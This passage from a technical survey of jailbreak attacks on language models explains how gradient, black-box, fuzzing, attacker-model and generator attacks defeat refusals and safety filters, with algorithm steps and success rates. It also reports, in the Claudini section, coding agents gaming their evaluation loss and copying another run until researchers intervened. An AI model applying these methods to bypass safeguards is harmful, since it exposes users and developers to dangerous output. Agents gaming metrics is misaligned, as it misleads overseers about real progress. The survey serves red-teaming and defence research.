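| I-GCG, with all three changes | 100% | 55 |

The longer target gave the largest improvement by itself, but it nearly doubled the number of steps. It mattered less in combination, since I-GCG still succeeded on 92% of requests without it, only four requests fewer. Without the borrowed suffix, the rate fell to 82%. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that a suffix can push a model away from refusal whatever the request is about.

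MAC, which Zhang and Wei published in 2024, keeps GCG's single swaps but replaces each gradient with a running average over recent steps, so one misleading gradient has less effect. In a comparison by Jia and colleagues, MAC succeeded on 56% of the requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was one more request than GCG.

Continuous relaxations avoid swapping tokens. ADC, by Hu and colleagues (2024), gives each position in the suffix a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, which ordinary gradient descent can adjust. The attack must still end with real tokens, and a mixture that works may not be close to any single token. ADC therefore narrows the mixtures as it nears the target. If the model has recently been getting about five target tokens wrong, each position keeps its $2^5 = 32$ highest-weighted tokens. Each position keeps two tokens when one target token is wrong, and one when none are wrong.

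*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 attacks with equal computing budgets and found that ADC's performance varied by model. On the small model Gemma-2-2B, ADC reached an average loss of 0.27, far below GCG's 1.78, but on Qwen2.5-7B its loss was 8.62, worse than GCG's 7.62.

Another attack never returns to real tokens. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. Their method, PEO, adds no suffix. It adjusts the embeddings $E$ of the harmful request itself to minimise

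$$-\log p(y \mid E) + \lambda \, \|E - E^{(0)}\|^2$$

The first term falls as the target $y$ becomes more likely, and the second penalises distance from the original embeddings $E^{(0)}$. The changes are so small that the nearest token to each altered embedding is still the original one, so converting the embeddings back into text gives the original request. If a run fails, PEO starts again with a target that also includes the beginning of a list or a heading, for up to four runs in total. PEO outperformed a GCG implementation and two other attacks on four open models.

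Li and colleagues describe the attack as invisible in the prompt. This is also its main limitation, because the attack depends on the altered numbers rather than the words, and an attacker cannot type those numbers into a chat or hide them in a repository. PEO therefore shows how small an internal change can defeat refusal, but it is weaker evidence of a danger to hosted coding assistants.

### Better objectives

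A suffix can reach a low loss and still fail to jailbreak the model. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) traced such failures on Llama-2-7B-Chat to the target's first token, whose loss stayed high while the loss on the later tokens was low.

For example, a target might have 20 tokens. Suffix A gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99, for a total loss of 3.19. Suffix B gives the first token 0.6 and each of the others 0.85, for a total loss of 3.60. GCG selects A because its loss is lower, but B is the better attack. With A, the model will probably open with an apology and never reach the later tokens that A made likely.

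Several researchers have changed the loss so that it measures refusal directly. TAO, by Xu and colleagues (2026), first collects refusals and then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} - \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the collected refusals become less likely.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes a loss that acts on the model's internal workings. The researchers ran GCG on Llama-2 to optimise suffixes for single requests, and the best of 50 suffixes worked on 92% of all the harmful requests. They concluded that some suffixes switch off refusal in general, rather than only forcing one target response. They then used interpretability methods to write a loss term that rewards this. On Llama-3, the success rate rose from 2% with ordinary GCG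 to over 56%, which is further evidence that GCG's low rates on newer models are partly due to a poor objective.

A loss can also reward harmful content. REINFORCE-GCG, by Geisler and colleagues (2025), samples several replies from the model, uses a classifier to score how harmful they are, and searches for suffixes that make the high-scoring replies more likely. A reply that opens cheerfully but then gives only fitness tips would get no reward. The drawback is that choosing among candidate suffixes this way takes about four times as many passes through the model as the standard method, according to Panfilov and colleagues.

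### Readable prompts

GCG's suffixes look so unlike ordinary writing that a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is, can catch them. In October 2023, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, proposed a search that keeps prompts fluent. It begins with a hand-written jailbreak and breeds variations on it with a genetic algorithm:

1. A language model rewrites the hand-written jailbreak many times, which produces a varied population of prompts.
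2. The algorithm scores each prompt by how likely the target model is to begin with a compliant opening. This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so AutoDAN needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients.
3. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and averages this with the word's score from the previous round. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts.
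4. It carries the best prompts over unchanged and picks parents from the rest, favouring high scores. Pairs of parents exchange sentences, and the language model rewrites some of the results.
5. It repeats the process until the target model's reply contains no stock refusal phrase or the allowed rounds run out.

The probability of choosing prompt $i$ as a parent is proportional to $e^{S_i}$, where $S_i$ is its score. A prompt whose loss is lower by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Weaker prompts can still be chosen, which helps the search avoid settling too early on one kind of prompt.

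Requiring readable prompts makes attacks less successful on models with stronger safety training. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, AutoDAN succeeded on every request to Vicuna but on only 26% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, about half of GCG's rate on that model. Fluent text is a small fraction of all possible prompts, so AutoDAN has fewer options. It also depends on its starting prompt, which may lose much of its advantage if the developer has trained the model against that style of jailbreak.

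### Generators that replace the search

An attacker who wants prompts for hundreds of requests can train a model to write them. Liao and Sun trained such a model on the suffixes that GCG discards. When they tested every candidate suffix from GCG's runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, instead of only the one with the lowest loss, the share of 30 requests with at least one success rose from 20% to 77%.

They repeated this for 445 requests and kept the suffixes that two automatic judges counted as successful. For 318 of the requests, they had suffixes that worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and suffixes that worked on Vicuna. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7B on pairs of requests and suffixes so that it could write suffixes for new requests. This generator, AmpleGCG, produces 200 varied suffixes in about four seconds.

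Liao and Sun tested AmpleGCG on 100 new requests, including 56 chosen because trying all of GCG's candidate suffixes had failed on them. AmpleGCG succeeded on 99% of the requests with 200 suffixes per request, and on 83% with 50. On average only 11 of the 200 suffixes worked, so the high success rate depends on making many attempts. They also used GCG to search for a universal suffix and saved the best suffix from each step. At least one of those 257 suffixes worked on 94% of the requests, compared with 39% for the final suffix alone. Much of AmpleGCG's advantage over ordinary GCG therefore comes from trying many suffixes, although it needs far less computation for each new request. An attacker with the weights can make these attempts privately, but the operator of a hosted service might notice so many failed versions of one request.

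*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator to write suffixes that people can read. Training alternates between improving the generator's current suggestions to obtain strong suffixes for the training requests and fine-tuning the generator on those suffixes. Once trained, the generator is about 800 times faster than earlier optimisation attacks. The method uses the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Attacker models that revise prompts after reading the target's answers need neither.

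Jia and colleagues compiled the following success rates. They took AdvPrompter's figures from its own paper and measured the others themselves.

| Attack | Main change from GCG | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 98% | 54% | 92% |
| MAC | Running average of gradients | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search over fluent text | 100% | 26% | 96% |
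| AmpleGCG | Trained generator | 66% | 28% | Not given |
| AdvPrompter | Trained generator, readable text | 64% | 24% | 74% |
| I-GCG | Several swaps, new start and target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AmpleGCG's 28% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat is far below the 99% that Liao and Sun report for the same model. The two tests used different requests and judges, and Liao and Sun allowed 200 attempts per request. The table is more reliable for judging which targets are hard than for comparing attacks. Most attacks that run a new search for each request defeat Vicuna and Mistral, so success on those models is weak evidence that one search is better than another.

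### Claudini: coding agents that write the algorithm

People designed the algorithms in all of these attacks. In March 2026, Panfilov and colleagues gave that job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the agent code and results for 33 attacks published between 2019 and 2026, along with an evaluation program that returned a loss. They asked it to write a search algorithm that achieved a lower loss and to keep going.

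In each round, the agent read the existing code and results and proposed a new algorithm to search for jailbreaks, rather than writing jailbreaks itself. It wrote the algorithm as a Python class, ran it on a graphics processor and used the result to plan the next attempt.

Every algorithm had the same suffix length and the same limit on arithmetic operations, so a new method couldn't do better just by running longer. For a model with $N$ parameters, the researchers counted $2N$ operations per token for a forward pass and another $4N$ for the backward pass, which computes gradients. An algorithm that uses gradients more often can therefore test fewer candidate suffixes.

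In one set of experiments, the target was ten tokens drawn at random. An algorithm can't exploit the meaning of such a target, so the loss measures only how well the algorithm searches. The researchers compared the agents with Optuna, a conventional program for tuning an algorithm's numerical settings. Optuna had 100 trials on each of 25 earlier attacks. The researchers also repeated the experiment with other agents, including OpenAI's Codex. The following losses are for Qwen2.5-7B.

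| Source of the algorithm | Loss on the development targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Best earlier attack, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

These losses are averages per target token. A loss of 1.70 corresponds to a typical probability of 18% for each token, and a loss of 0.12 corresponds to 89%.

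On new targets for Llama-2-7B, Opus 4.6's algorithm with the lowest development loss did worse than GCG. Its loss was 4.49, compared with 4.15 for GCG with its original settings and 3.05 for GCG tuned by Optuna. Averaged over five models, though, the new algorithm's loss was 1.85, lower than the 2.51 of the best tuned earlier attack.

#### Results against a safeguard model and a hardened model

The researchers also had Claude Code develop attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that other systems can use as a filter. The model reads a safety policy and a message, reasons about them and labels the message safe or unsafe. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful request so that the filter skips its reasoning and labels the request safe.

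The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the revised results of *Claudini*, the best new method succeeded on 80% of these requests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier attack. That earlier attack, by Qizhang Li and colleagues (2024), shares the name I-GCG with a different attack by Jia and colleagues.

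The rates were lower in the March 2026 version, at 40% for the best new method and at most 10% for the earlier attacks. That same method scores 75% in the revised results, so these rates depend heavily on the test conditions, though the new methods lead in both versions. Even if a prompt passes the filter, the model behind it may still refuse.

The other test was prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model whose developers trained it to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In each of 50 tasks, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed word instead of doing the user's task, and could add 20 optimised tokens to a planted instruction. The best algorithms from Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, while the strongest earlier attack, after tuning by Optuna, succeeded 82% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Opus's 84%.

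The agents had developed these algorithms on random targets and on other models, which makes the result more impressive. However, the algorithm still needed Meta-SecAlign's own gradients to find a suffix for each task. The researchers also gave the suffixes to the model as token numbers. Some would turn into different tokens if they were saved as text and read back, so the success rate for text planted in a file could be lower.

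#### What the agents contributed

Most of the improvement came from recombining known parts. In the first run against the safeguard model, versions based on MAC and on TAO reached losses of about 4.2 each. Claude Code combined MAC's running average with TAO's way of choosing candidates, and the loss fell to 1.84. Adjusting the settings brought it to 1.19. The agent later added a schedule that changes two tokens at a time for most of the run and one at a time near the end. In a second run, the agent's best algorithm merged several swaps in one step, much as Jia and colleagues' I-GCG does. It also repeatedly altered a few random tokens in its best suffix to escape dead ends.

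On the random targets, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same algorithm, apart from a few settings. It combines ADC with the gradient scaling from Qizhang Li and colleagues' attack. When Opus 4.6 had no library of earlier attacks, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, and Optuna did better than 2.12 by tuning an existing attack. The agent was very good at combining and adjusting published ideas, but the experiment gives little evidence that it could have invented them. Panfilov and colleagues report no fundamentally new algorithm. They regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, because their set-up made the agent run a full attack to test each idea.

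The agents also needed supervision. After about 95 versions in the first safeguard run, Claude Code began lowering its development loss without improving the algorithm, for example by searching for lucky random starting points or starting each run from the previous best suffix. The loss fell as low as 0.028, but these changes did not help on new requests. Codex found that it could put the random target into the starting suffix, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, Codex copied from a Claude Code run on the same machines, so the researchers rewound the session.

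#### A coding assistant as the attacker's tool

*Claudini* shows that a coding assistant can help break language models without itself being jailbroken. Under the published instructions, the agent studies earlier attacks and tries to write an optimiser with a lower loss. It never has to write malware or answer a harmful request, so safety training that focuses on harmful answers may not prevent this use. Refusing such tasks would also obstruct legitimate researchers, who need the same programs to test defences.

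A small group could afford this work. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions, which cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for Codex and $20 for the service that ran Kimi, and each run used five data-centre graphics processors. With Codex, an experiment on random targets took about 19 minutes on average, so 100 would take roughly 32 hours. Panfilov and colleagues consider the potential for serious misuse limited because an attacker still needs the target's weights and the new methods do not greatly increase the strength of jailbreaks.

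Tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss across the five models from 4.43 to 3.26, so a defence that withstands GCG with its original settings may fail against the same attack with better ones. Panfilov and colleagues argue that developers should, at a minimum, test any new defence against attacks that an agent has improved in this way.

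## Attacks that see only the model's answers

The companies behind most commercial coding assistants keep their models' weights private, so an outsider cannot run GCG on them directly. How fast a black-box search can improve a prompt depends on the information in each answer. Some services report output token probabilities, which an attacker can use much like a loss. If a service returns only text, the attacker can use a judge to rate the replies or keep trying until one is harmful.

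### Random search with output probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used a very simple search. They wrote a template by hand, with rules that push the model to open its reply in a certain way, put the harmful request inside it, and added a 25-token suffix. At each step, the algorithm replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and queries the model. It keeps the change only if "Sure" becomes more likely as the first token of the reply. A run lasts up to 10,000 steps.

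Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1% to 0.2%. The model still refuses almost every time, so a person reading the replies would notice no difference, but the algorithm has found an improvement to build on.

OpenAI began to report token probabilities in December 2023, but only for the 20 most likely tokens. This limit made little difference, because a suitable template usually brought "Sure" into the top 20. Random variation was a bigger problem. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, the probabilities varied even with the settings that should make its output repeatable, so a change that looks like an improvement may be due to chance.

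The tests used 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The template alone never succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rate rose from 28% with the template alone to 96% with the full method. The template alone succeeded every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so search was unnecessary. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, and adding random search barely helped. A template rewritten for that model reached 72%, and search then raised the rate to 100%. These rates therefore partly measure the researchers' skill at writing templates.

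Anthropic's interface did not return token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude models either with suffixes optimised on GPT-4 or by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. With up to 100 tries per request, prefilling had a 100% success rate on the Claude models they list, although the judge wrongly counted a number of Claude 2.1's replies as successes.

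### PAIR: an attacker model that revises its prompts

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, needed only the text of the replies. Their attack, PAIR, gives the search to an attacker model:

1. The attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a prompt meant to obtain an answer to it.
2. The target answers. It sees only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
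3. A judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score. It writes an assessment of the attempt and then a revised prompt.

A refusal often contains a reason, which the attacker model can address in its next prompt. The researchers gave it one of three approaches: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. Role-play alone could account for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

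PAIR runs 30 such conversations with up to three prompts each, so it sends at most 90 queries per request. Most jailbreaks came from the first or second prompt in a conversation, and in conversations of more than 50 prompts the attacker model began to repeat itself. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from starting 30 separate conversations than from learning from refusals.

On 100 requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2, 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and none with Claude 2.1. These rates may be too low, because the researchers chose a judge that seldom counts a harmless reply as a jailbreak but had missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in a check against human labels. An attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents, while GCG needed 1.8 hours and a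 large graphics processor.

### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In the attack, called TAP, the attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt, and a second model, the evaluator, discards weak ones at two points in every round. TAP usually runs with four revisions per prompt (the branching factor), at most ten prompts kept after each round (the width), and ten rounds (the depth).

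The tree starts small. The first round turns the original request into 4 candidates. If all of them survive, the second round produces 16, of which TAP keeps 10. Every later round can then begin with 10 prompts and goes as follows:

1. The attacker model writes four revisions of each prompt, which makes 40 candidates.
2. The evaluator removes candidates that no longer ask for the same thing. A request for ransomware may have drifted into a question about recovering from ransomware, for instance. Suppose it removes 12.
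3. TAP sends the remaining 28 to the target.
4. The evaluator scores the 28 replies from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
5. If no reply scores 10, TAP keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and deletes the other 18.

This round makes 136 model calls: 40 to write the candidates, 40 to check their subject, 28 to get replies from the target and 28 to score them. Published query counts include only the calls to the target, so they understate the total. If the evaluator never removed anything, ten rounds would take 4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340 queries, within the maximum of 400 that Mehrotra and colleagues give. In practice, most searches ended much sooner.

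The researchers removed TAP's changes to PAIR one at a time to measure what each contributes, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers ran that version 40 times per request to make up for its smaller tree. Without the check for drift, it succeeded on 72% and needed an average of 55.4 queries. The check also improves the success rate because, without it, candidates that have changed the subject can fill all ten places and push out the useful ones.

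The tests of random search used the same 50 requests and the same kind of judge, so the results are roughly comparable. The figures for PAIR and TAP below are from Mehrotra and colleagues, who used Vicuna as the attacker model. The average numbers of queries are in brackets.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Template with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) | 100% |
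| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) | No probabilities available |

A judge's score is a poor guide against Llama-2 if the model answers every candidate with the same flat refusal. Every candidate then gets the lowest score, so TAP has no basis for choosing which ten to keep, although token probabilities would still distinguish the candidates.

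The judge also accepts some replies that are not successful jailbreaks. Mehrotra and colleagues put GPT-4's false positive rate at 13%. TAP stops at the first reply the judge accepts, so one such mistake can cause a failed search to be recorded as a success. The researchers therefore also checked the replies by hand, and TAP still beat PAIR by 18 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo.

Besides attacking chat models, TAP can search for planted text that misleads a coding agent, if the evaluator scores the agent's actions.

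### Mutation and repetition

Programmers have long tested software by fuzzing: feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs and keeping those that make it misbehave. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to jailbreaks. The tool starts with 77 jailbreak templates that people had written and posted online, each with a gap for the harmful question. It picks a template, has ChatGPT alter it, inserts the question and sends the result to the target model. A small classifier then checks whether the reply shows that the attack succeeded. If it did, the new template joins the pool and may be altered again.

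ChatGPT alters a template in one of five ways. It can write a new one in the same style, cross two templates, add text at the beginning, shorten the template or rephrase it. Choosing which template to alter is harder, since the tool should favour those that have done well without neglecting the rest. A standard rule from earlier fuzzers gives each template the score

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n+1}}$$

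where $\bar{r}$ is its average reward so far, $n$ is how often the tool has picked it, $N$ is the total number of rounds and $c$ is a constant. Take $c = 1$ and $N = 40$. A template with an average reward of 0.6 after 20 picks scores 1.19, while one with an average of 0.3 after a single pick scores 2.22, so the tool tries the second again. Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still get stuck on the descendants of one early success. Their own version arranges the templates in a family tree, sometimes stops at an older template instead of its latest descendant, and gives smaller rewards to long lines of descent.

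On both ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, the best single starting template already worked on 99 of 100 questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, all 77 templates failed on 46 questions. These questions were a better test of the fuzzer, which could make up to 500 queries for each. The researchers report success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama-2 even when the starting templates had failed.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes random changes to a harmful request, such as shuffling letters and adding stray capitals, and sends it to the model. The attack repeats this with fresh changes until a reply is harmful, without keeping a pool of prompts or using failed attempts to guide later ones. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

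The success rate rose with the number of attempts $N$ along a curve close to a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models, and researchers can fit them to a short run to forecast a long one. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests after 100 attempts and $b$ is 0.3. Multiplying the attempts by ten halves the left-hand side, so the rate reaches about 32% after 1,000 attempts and 56% after 10,000. If every request had the same fixed chance of success on every attempt, the rate would pass 99% well before 10,000 attempts. The slower rise suggests that requests differ greatly in difficulty, with the attack succeeding early on a few easy ones and needing thousands of attempts on hard ones.

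A low success rate in a test with one attempt per request is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who can make thousands of attempts would succeed. But the curve describes an average over requests, and forecasting the success rate for far more attempts than anyone has made requires assuming that the curve keeps its shape.

### Attackers that learn from earlier attacks

PAIR and TAP begin each request with no memory of the previous one. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) describes an attack that keeps a library of strategies. Unlike the similarly named AutoDAN, it is not a white-box attack. When a revised prompt scores higher than the one before it, a language model compares the two and records what changed as a named strategy. The library stores the strategy with the target's reply to the earlier prompt. When the target gives a similar reply to a later request, the attack looks up what helped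 last time. It can start without any human strategies, and it reached a success rate of 88.5% on a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Adding strategies that people had devised raised this to 93.4%, so the attack had not discovered every useful strategy that people already knew.

Reinforcement learning stores the experience in the attacker model's weights instead. The attacker model writes prompts $P$, the target answers, and a judge turns each answer into a reward $r$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward:

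$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(P, \text{reply}) \,\right]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the attacker model's distribution over prompts. The formula doesn't require access to the target's weights, but training can take a very large number of queries before the first real attack. The attacker may also find one trick that the judge rewards and keep repeating it. Perez and colleagues ran into this problem in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), when they trained a model to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Their most heavily optimised attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time, largely with variations on a single question. To discourage this, developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model, or a reward for variety. A trained attacker may also overfit to the target and judge used in training.

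Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may not need special training to jailbreak other models. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) a system prompt that told them to jailbreak another model, then left them to converse with it. They tested nine targets with 70 harmful requests. Pooled over all the pairings of attacker and target, the success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. Success varied widely by target, with Claude 4 Sonnet resisting nearly all the attempts and DeepSeek-V3 complying with most of the requests.

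### Do stronger models make stronger attackers?

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) compared more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, and found that more capable models were better attackers. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If that pattern holds, a fixed attacker model will do worse as targets improve, so testing a new model with an old attacker will make it look safer than it is.

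The attacker model's willingness to write jailbreaks matters as well as its ability. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR against Vicuna with three different attackers. It succeeded on 88% of requests with the open model Mixtral, 78% with the much smaller Vicuna, and only 69% with GPT-3.5. They suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training got in the way, although they also had more trouble getting it to answer in the required format. Mehrotra and colleagues likewise wanted an attacker that would not refuse to write prompts for harmful requests, and they used Vicuna.

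Attackers can get round a model's refusal to write attacks. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called J2, in which the attacker jailbreaks a model and then has it jailbreak other models or further copies of itself. An attacker with an open model can also remove the refusal direction from its weights, as Arditi and colleagues did cheaply. Refusals by the best hosted models therefore help most while open models remain clearly worse at writing attacks.

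Strong models also differ in how well they write search algorithms, the task that Panfilov and colleagues gave to coding agents. When the agents started with only GCG's code and internet access, Claude Opus 4.6 found a published way to speed up the search and downloaded a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings and ended with a much higher loss. The comparison covers only one kind of research task, so it doesn't show which model would write the more persuasive jailbreak.

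### What each attack needs

| Attack | Feedback | Queries per request | Form of the prompt | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, for comparison | Gradients | About 256,000 | Unreadable suffix | 1.8 hours on a large graphics processor |
| Random search | Token probabilities | Up to 10,000 per run | Readable template, unreadable suffix | 21 minutes for 4,000 steps on Llama-3-8B |
| PAIR | Judge's verdict and the reply | At most 90 | Ordinary English | Under $0.03 on Vicuna |
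| TAP | Judge's score and the reply | At most 400 | Ordinary English | Under $3 on commercial models |
| GPTFuzzer | Success or failure | At most 500 in the test on Llama-2 | Ordinary English | Over 300 million ChatGPT tokens for the whole project |
| Best-of-N | Success or failure | Up to 10,000 | Request with scrambled text | Up to 10,000 replies from the target |

The operator of a hosted service may notice long runs of similar requests, so the short searches of PAIR and TAP are more practical than their lower success rates suggest. Best-of-N is the easiest of these attacks to run and probably among the easiest to notice. Random search usually takes fewer steps than its maximum of 10,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that most requests to the open models they tested took fewer than 200 steps when the search began with a suffix from an easier request.

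A user who wants malware from a hosted coding assistant can read its replies, so they can run any of the attacks that need only text. Someone who plants instructions in a repository usually can't see how the victim's agent responds, so they have to search for a working prompt using a surrogate, such as their own copy of the product.

### Tests on models that change

A hosted model can change between two tests. A jailbreak template that Yu and colleagues used worked on an early version of GPT-3.5 but stopped working after OpenAI updated the model. When they added text to the beginning of the template, it worked on both versions. Someone who retested only the original template would have wrongly concluded that the update had fixed the problem.

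Changes to the interface also affect which attacks work. Two earlier attacks recovered token probabilities through a setting that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped the setting from affecting the reported probabilities, which disabled both attacks without making the model any better at refusing. A company that starts to offer prefilling or token probabilities gives attackers a new method, even if the model's weights stay the same.

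Researchers who see only a model's answers often can't tell which part of a service has changed. Mehrotra and colleagues found that GCG suffixes transferred to GPT models less often than earlier papers had reported. They suspected that OpenAI had updated the models, but they could not check. The success rate might also fall because of a new filter in front of the model, a different system prompt or a different judge.

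A black-box success is still good evidence that the service, as it stood on that date, would produce a harmful answer within that number of queries. A failure proves much less, as with white-box attacks. Comparisons between attacks stay valid for longer than the success rates, provided that the researchers ran both attacks on the same model version at about the same time, as with TAP and PAIR. The rates for GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet are poor estimates for the models behind coding assistants in 2026, since the models and the attackers have improved. Researchers can make their results easier to check later by recording the exact model version, the dates and the number of attempts, and by rerunning old attacks alongside new ones.

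## Whether attacks transfer to closed models, and how success is counted

Most coding assistants run on closed models, so white-box attacks such as GCG threaten them mainly through transfer from open models. Published success rates for transfer range from zero to almost 90%, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers count success differently.

### GCG's transfer test

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, using 25 harmful requests. They optimised a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 new requests to five closed models.

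| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
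| Each suffix in turn, until one works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets up to four tries per request, one with each of the three short suffixes and one with the joined suffix. The paper's text gives higher figures than the table for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give repeatable answers, but they sampled eight replies from PaLM-2 for each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. PaLM-2 therefore had more chances to fail, and its 66.0% is not comparable with GPT-4's 46.9%.

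Joining the suffixes made attacks much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which more often responded to the long input by asking what the user meant. An attacker who can't test suffixes on the target has no way to know whether a single suffix or a joined one will work better.

### Why some suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made Vicuna a partial copy of ChatGPT. Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between independently trained models. If this explanation is right, Claude 2's 2.1% may be low only because nobody had optimised a suffix on a copy of Claude.

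The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Zou and colleagues proposed making copies of other closed models to test whether transfer to them improves. They found that suffixes from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better, but that result is an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show that a copy of Claude is the best surrogate for attacking Claude. Copying from ChatGPT also doesn't explain why adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Only one suffix came from that larger group of models, so the increase may be partly luck.

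Overfitting could explain why transfer got worse when the search ran for longer. Early in a run, a token swap that lowers the loss on all four open models probably exploits something that many chat models share. Once those gains run out, the search can lower the loss further only by fitting peculiarities of the four models, and it may replace tokens that worked on other models. An attacker can limit this by periodically testing the suffix on a model left out of the search. Zou and colleagues instead kept the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so stopping earlier might have given higher transfer rates than those in the table.

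### The dispute over reliability

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried to reproduce the transfer on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes for each of the three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, then measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the plain request. The suffixes transferred to some extent to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero.

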